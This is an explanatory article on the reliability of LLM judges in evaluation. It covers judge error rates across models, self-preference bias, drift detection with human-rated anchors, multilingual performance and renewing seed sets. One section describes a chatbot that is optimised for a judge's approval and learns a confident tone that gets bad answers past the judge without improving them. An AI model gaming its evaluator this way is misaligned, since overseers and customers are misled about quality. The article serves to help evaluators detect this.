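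The clearer difference was in the judges' sensitivity, although Fiedler's discussion emphasises their low specificity on Gemma 3's biology answers. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. With these figures, the formula predicts a corrected score for Gemma 3 that is about 46 points too low, and the actual estimate was 52 points too low. Gemma 4 31B also passed 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, even though the two models are from the same family. Since both judges had the same low sensitivity, the cause probably lies in Gemma 3's responses, which may have contained too little reasoning for a judge that couldn't see the final answer.

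Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's discrimination on each model and calculating an interval for the difference. In biology, this would have given a clear warning, because Mistral Large's discrimination was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3. In maths, the values were 0.52 and 0.40 and the interval for the difference included zero, yet using one model's error rates for the other still produced a confident wrong answer. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that error rates carry over.

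These judges were weak on this task, so a better judge would probably cause smaller errors. But other evidence suggests that error rates depend on the evaluated model. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges' choices between pairs of responses with people's choices. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model by 5 to 11 percentage points. Family alone was a poor predictor of this bias, though. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.

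### Optimising a system for the judge's approval

Error rates can also change because developers use the judge to improve the system. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's answers are good, and the company has it rewrite any answer that Judge A fails until one passes. If the rewrites are no better or worse than first attempts, 87.5% of the answers that reach customers are good, up from 70%. But if Judge A always gives the same answer the same verdict, it now passes all of these answers, including the bad ones. Its specificity on them is zero, although it is still 0.70 on the January seed set.

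Training a system for a judge's approval can do more damage. The pass rate rises if the answers improve, but also if the bad answers become more like those the judge tends to miss. Suppose the chatbot learns a confident tone that lowers Judge A's specificity to 0.10 without improving its answers. The raw pass rate rises from 72% to 90%. Correcting it with the January error rates gives 100%, although 30% of the answers are still bad. A team that keeps whichever version scores higher is also optimising for the judge, though more slowly.

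Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this can happen to a whole research field. Her examples come from systems that search for documents and write answers from them, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems.
2. Developers build similar judges into their systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data.
3. The systems improve by human standards too, so more developers do the same.
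4. The evaluating judge increasingly sees outputs that a similar judge has already approved, so its scores partly measure how closely a system matches the judge.
5. Worse systems can then rank above better ones, and companies may adopt them.

The human labels from step 1 cover systems built before step 2. Retesting the judge against those labels gives the same high agreement, however much the systems have changed since. Dietz therefore asks for new human judgments on current systems in every round of evaluation.

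Using several judges, or judges from different families, doesn't fully solve the problem. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter version of the argument from the University of New Hampshire, says that developers can build any such safeguard into their systems too. Human judgment is the exception because it stays outside the system.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. In one study that Dietz cites, reranking documents with a judge improved several entries to a 2024 retrieval competition, according to human assessors, which supports step 3. She also cites studies showing that judges become unreliable when they grade systems that contain similar judges. But hers is a position paper without new measurements, and it doesn't show how often worse systems have actually been ranked above better ones.

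Developers can partly build human judgment into a system by training it on human labels they already have, and the system could learn what impresses a hurried labeller. But they can't get a careful human verdict on an output before it exists.

Keeping a seed set sealed stops developers from tuning the judge on the test items and makes a future judge less likely to have seen the labels during training, but it doesn't keep the set's results accurate when the answers being judged change. In the confident chatbot example, the January set would have given the wrong specificity for the new answers even if it had been completely secret. Dietz is right that an old set can't requalify a judge for a system that has since adapted to that judge.

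An old sealed set is still useful. If a new judge misses faults in the old outputs, the evaluator can reject it without collecting new labels. The evaluator can also give the sealed prompts to the new chatbot and have people label its answers, which keeps the questions comparable. Because the old outputs and labels never change, running the judge on them again can reveal a change in the judge.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

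A provider can update a judge's model without announcing it. If the chatbot's average score then falls, the company can't tell whether the answers got worse or the judge became stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li uses answers with human ratings, called anchors, to tell these apart:

1. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside 200 rated answers and records the average gap between the judge's scores and people's.
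2. A running test watches the scores of new outputs and raises a system alarm if quality seems to have fallen.
3. After every fifth new output, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
4. A separate running test raises an anchor alarm if the gap on the anchors has changed. A worse chatbot can't set it off, because the anchors aren't its new answers.
5. If the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm, or within 300 outputs after it, the method blames the judge. If only the system alarm sounds in that time, it blames the system.

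The anchor test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + bet × (usual gap − current gap)]

The evaluator chooses the size of each bet from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor in square brackets averages 1, and the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li ran ten such tests on the HelpSteer2 answers, one in each direction for each of five qualities, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10% however long the monitoring lasted. On the same data, the more common approach of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

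Li tried the method on HelpSteer2 and on a collection of rated summaries. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change started after the first 300. The lenient judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a real version change from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strict judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro with instructions to mark harder.

| What changed | Intended verdict | Correct, HelpSteer2 | Correct, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
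| System got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge became more lenient | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge became stricter | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge became stricter and system got worse | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

When the judge became lenient, the method never attributed the change to the system, but Li notes that this result was partly guaranteed because the system alarm responds only to falling scores. The strict judge was the harder test. The anchor alarm for the lenient judge was also slow, typically coming about 500 outputs after the change.

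The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of anchors. With only 50 anchors, one scored after every twentieth output, and a shorter wait of 50 outputs, the system alarm usually came too far ahead of the anchor alarm. As a result, the method attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes on HelpSteer2 to the system. When both the judge and the system have changed, as in the last row of the table, the method reports only the judge change, so the company must recalibrate the judge before it can find out that its chatbot got worse.

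Li's test measures the average gap, which can stay the same while a judge gets worse. On the balanced seed set, Judge A passes 90 good outputs and 30 bad ones. If an update made it pass 80 good and 40 bad, it would still pass 120 in total and the average gap would be unchanged, but its discrimination would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. Something similar may have happened in Li's data, where the version change moved the average correctness score by less than 0.01, but the two versions gave the same score to only 70% of answers. Evaluators using pass/fail judges should therefore track good and bad anchors separately.

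An evaluator who knows that the judge has changed doesn't need to wait for an alarm. Running the strong judge on all 200 anchors costs about 31 cents at Li's prices, so the evaluator can do it after every announced update and once a week in between, and compare sensitivity and specificity with the earlier results. Running the unchanged judge twice beforehand shows how many verdicts vary by chance.

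### Moving to another language

A new language changes the outputs and may also change how well the judge processes them. Mikhailov and colleagues tested their judges in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. They had people translate 20 English instructions into the other six languages, and had models write new responses in each. A native or near-native speaker compared each pair of responses on five criteria, such as relevance and naturalness, and chose the better response or declared a tie on each.

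The median judge's agreement with people, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts, was 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other languages. The best judge also varied by language and criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average in six languages but led in only 12 of the 35 combinations, and eight other judges led in the rest. An evaluator who chose a judge by its English results could easily pick the wrong one for Urdu.

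Some of these differences come from things other than language. The judges declared far fewer ties than people did, so they had an advantage wherever people rarely declared ties. On overall quality, people declared ties for 2% of the Hindi pairs and 34% of the Urdu ones. On naturalness, they did so for 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95% of the French ones, which looks more like a difference in how labellers used the tie option than in the responses. Only one person labelled each pair, so the data aren't enough to confirm this. The English part also has more instructions and older response models. The results are good evidence that performance varies between collections, but weaker evidence that a judge is better at one language than another.

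Researchers don't always check this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned automated judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that these 33 papers tended to trust the judges too much and usually relied on a single one.

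A seed set translated into Spanish can show whether the judge reads Spanish, and factual labels should often still be correct after translation. But a translated English answer may not contain the mistakes that a chatbot makes when it writes in Spanish, and a label for tone or naturalness has to come from someone who has read the Spanish text.

### Renewing the seed set

How much new labelling an evaluator needs depends on what has changed.

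| Event | Use of the old set | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, instructions or pass mark changes | Run the new judge on it | None at first, if the old outputs still resemble current ones |
| The evaluated model changes | Check that the judge is unchanged | A random sample of the new model's outputs |
| Developers have optimised the system for the judge | Check that the judge is unchanged | A random sample, with extra outputs that the judge passed |
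| A new language, subject or type of request appears | Reject judges that fail even on familiar outputs | A separate sample for each |
| People change the criterion | Use it again after relabelling | Old items that the change affects, and some new ones |
| The pass rate moves for no known reason | Check that the judge is unchanged | A small random sample |
| Nothing seems to have changed | Run the judge on it regularly | A small random sample from time to time |

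The AGO protocol likewise calls for new labelled cases in each new subject area. The extra passed outputs matter after optimisation because the remaining faults are in outputs the judge passes. In the example of the rewritten answers, Judge A passes everything the chatbot sends, so people who checked only the answers it failed would have nothing to label.

People should label the new outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator should calculate error rates for the new batch separately, because combining the new labels with the old ones could hide a fall in specificity. The evaluator should also record each batch's date, the versions of the judge and the evaluated model, the language and the wording of the criterion. Over several batches, the evaluator can then see whether the judge's discrimination is falling.

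A small sample can reveal a large drop in a judge's performance but not a slight one. Suppose people label 200 outputs from a new model and find 60 bad ones, and the judge needs a specificity of at least 0.65. If it catches 27 of the 60, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.57, and the evaluator should stop using the judge. If it catches 36, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.71, so the judge may or may not meet the requirement. For routine monitoring, that may be good enough to keep using the judge while people label more outputs. For a release decision, the judge should have to pass the full qualification test on the new outputs.

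The old set needs checking too, because people's standards can change. The evaluator can periodically have people relabel a random sample of it without seeing the earlier labels. If many of the new labels differ from the old ones, a gap between the judge and the old labels no longer shows that the judge has changed. In that case, Li recommends relabelling the anchors to set a new baseline.

If its labels are still valid, an unchanged old set can show that a judge has become stricter, more lenient or less accurate on familiar outputs. It can't show whether the judge catches kinds of faults that the set doesn't contain, or whether the evaluated model has learned to get bad answers past the judge.
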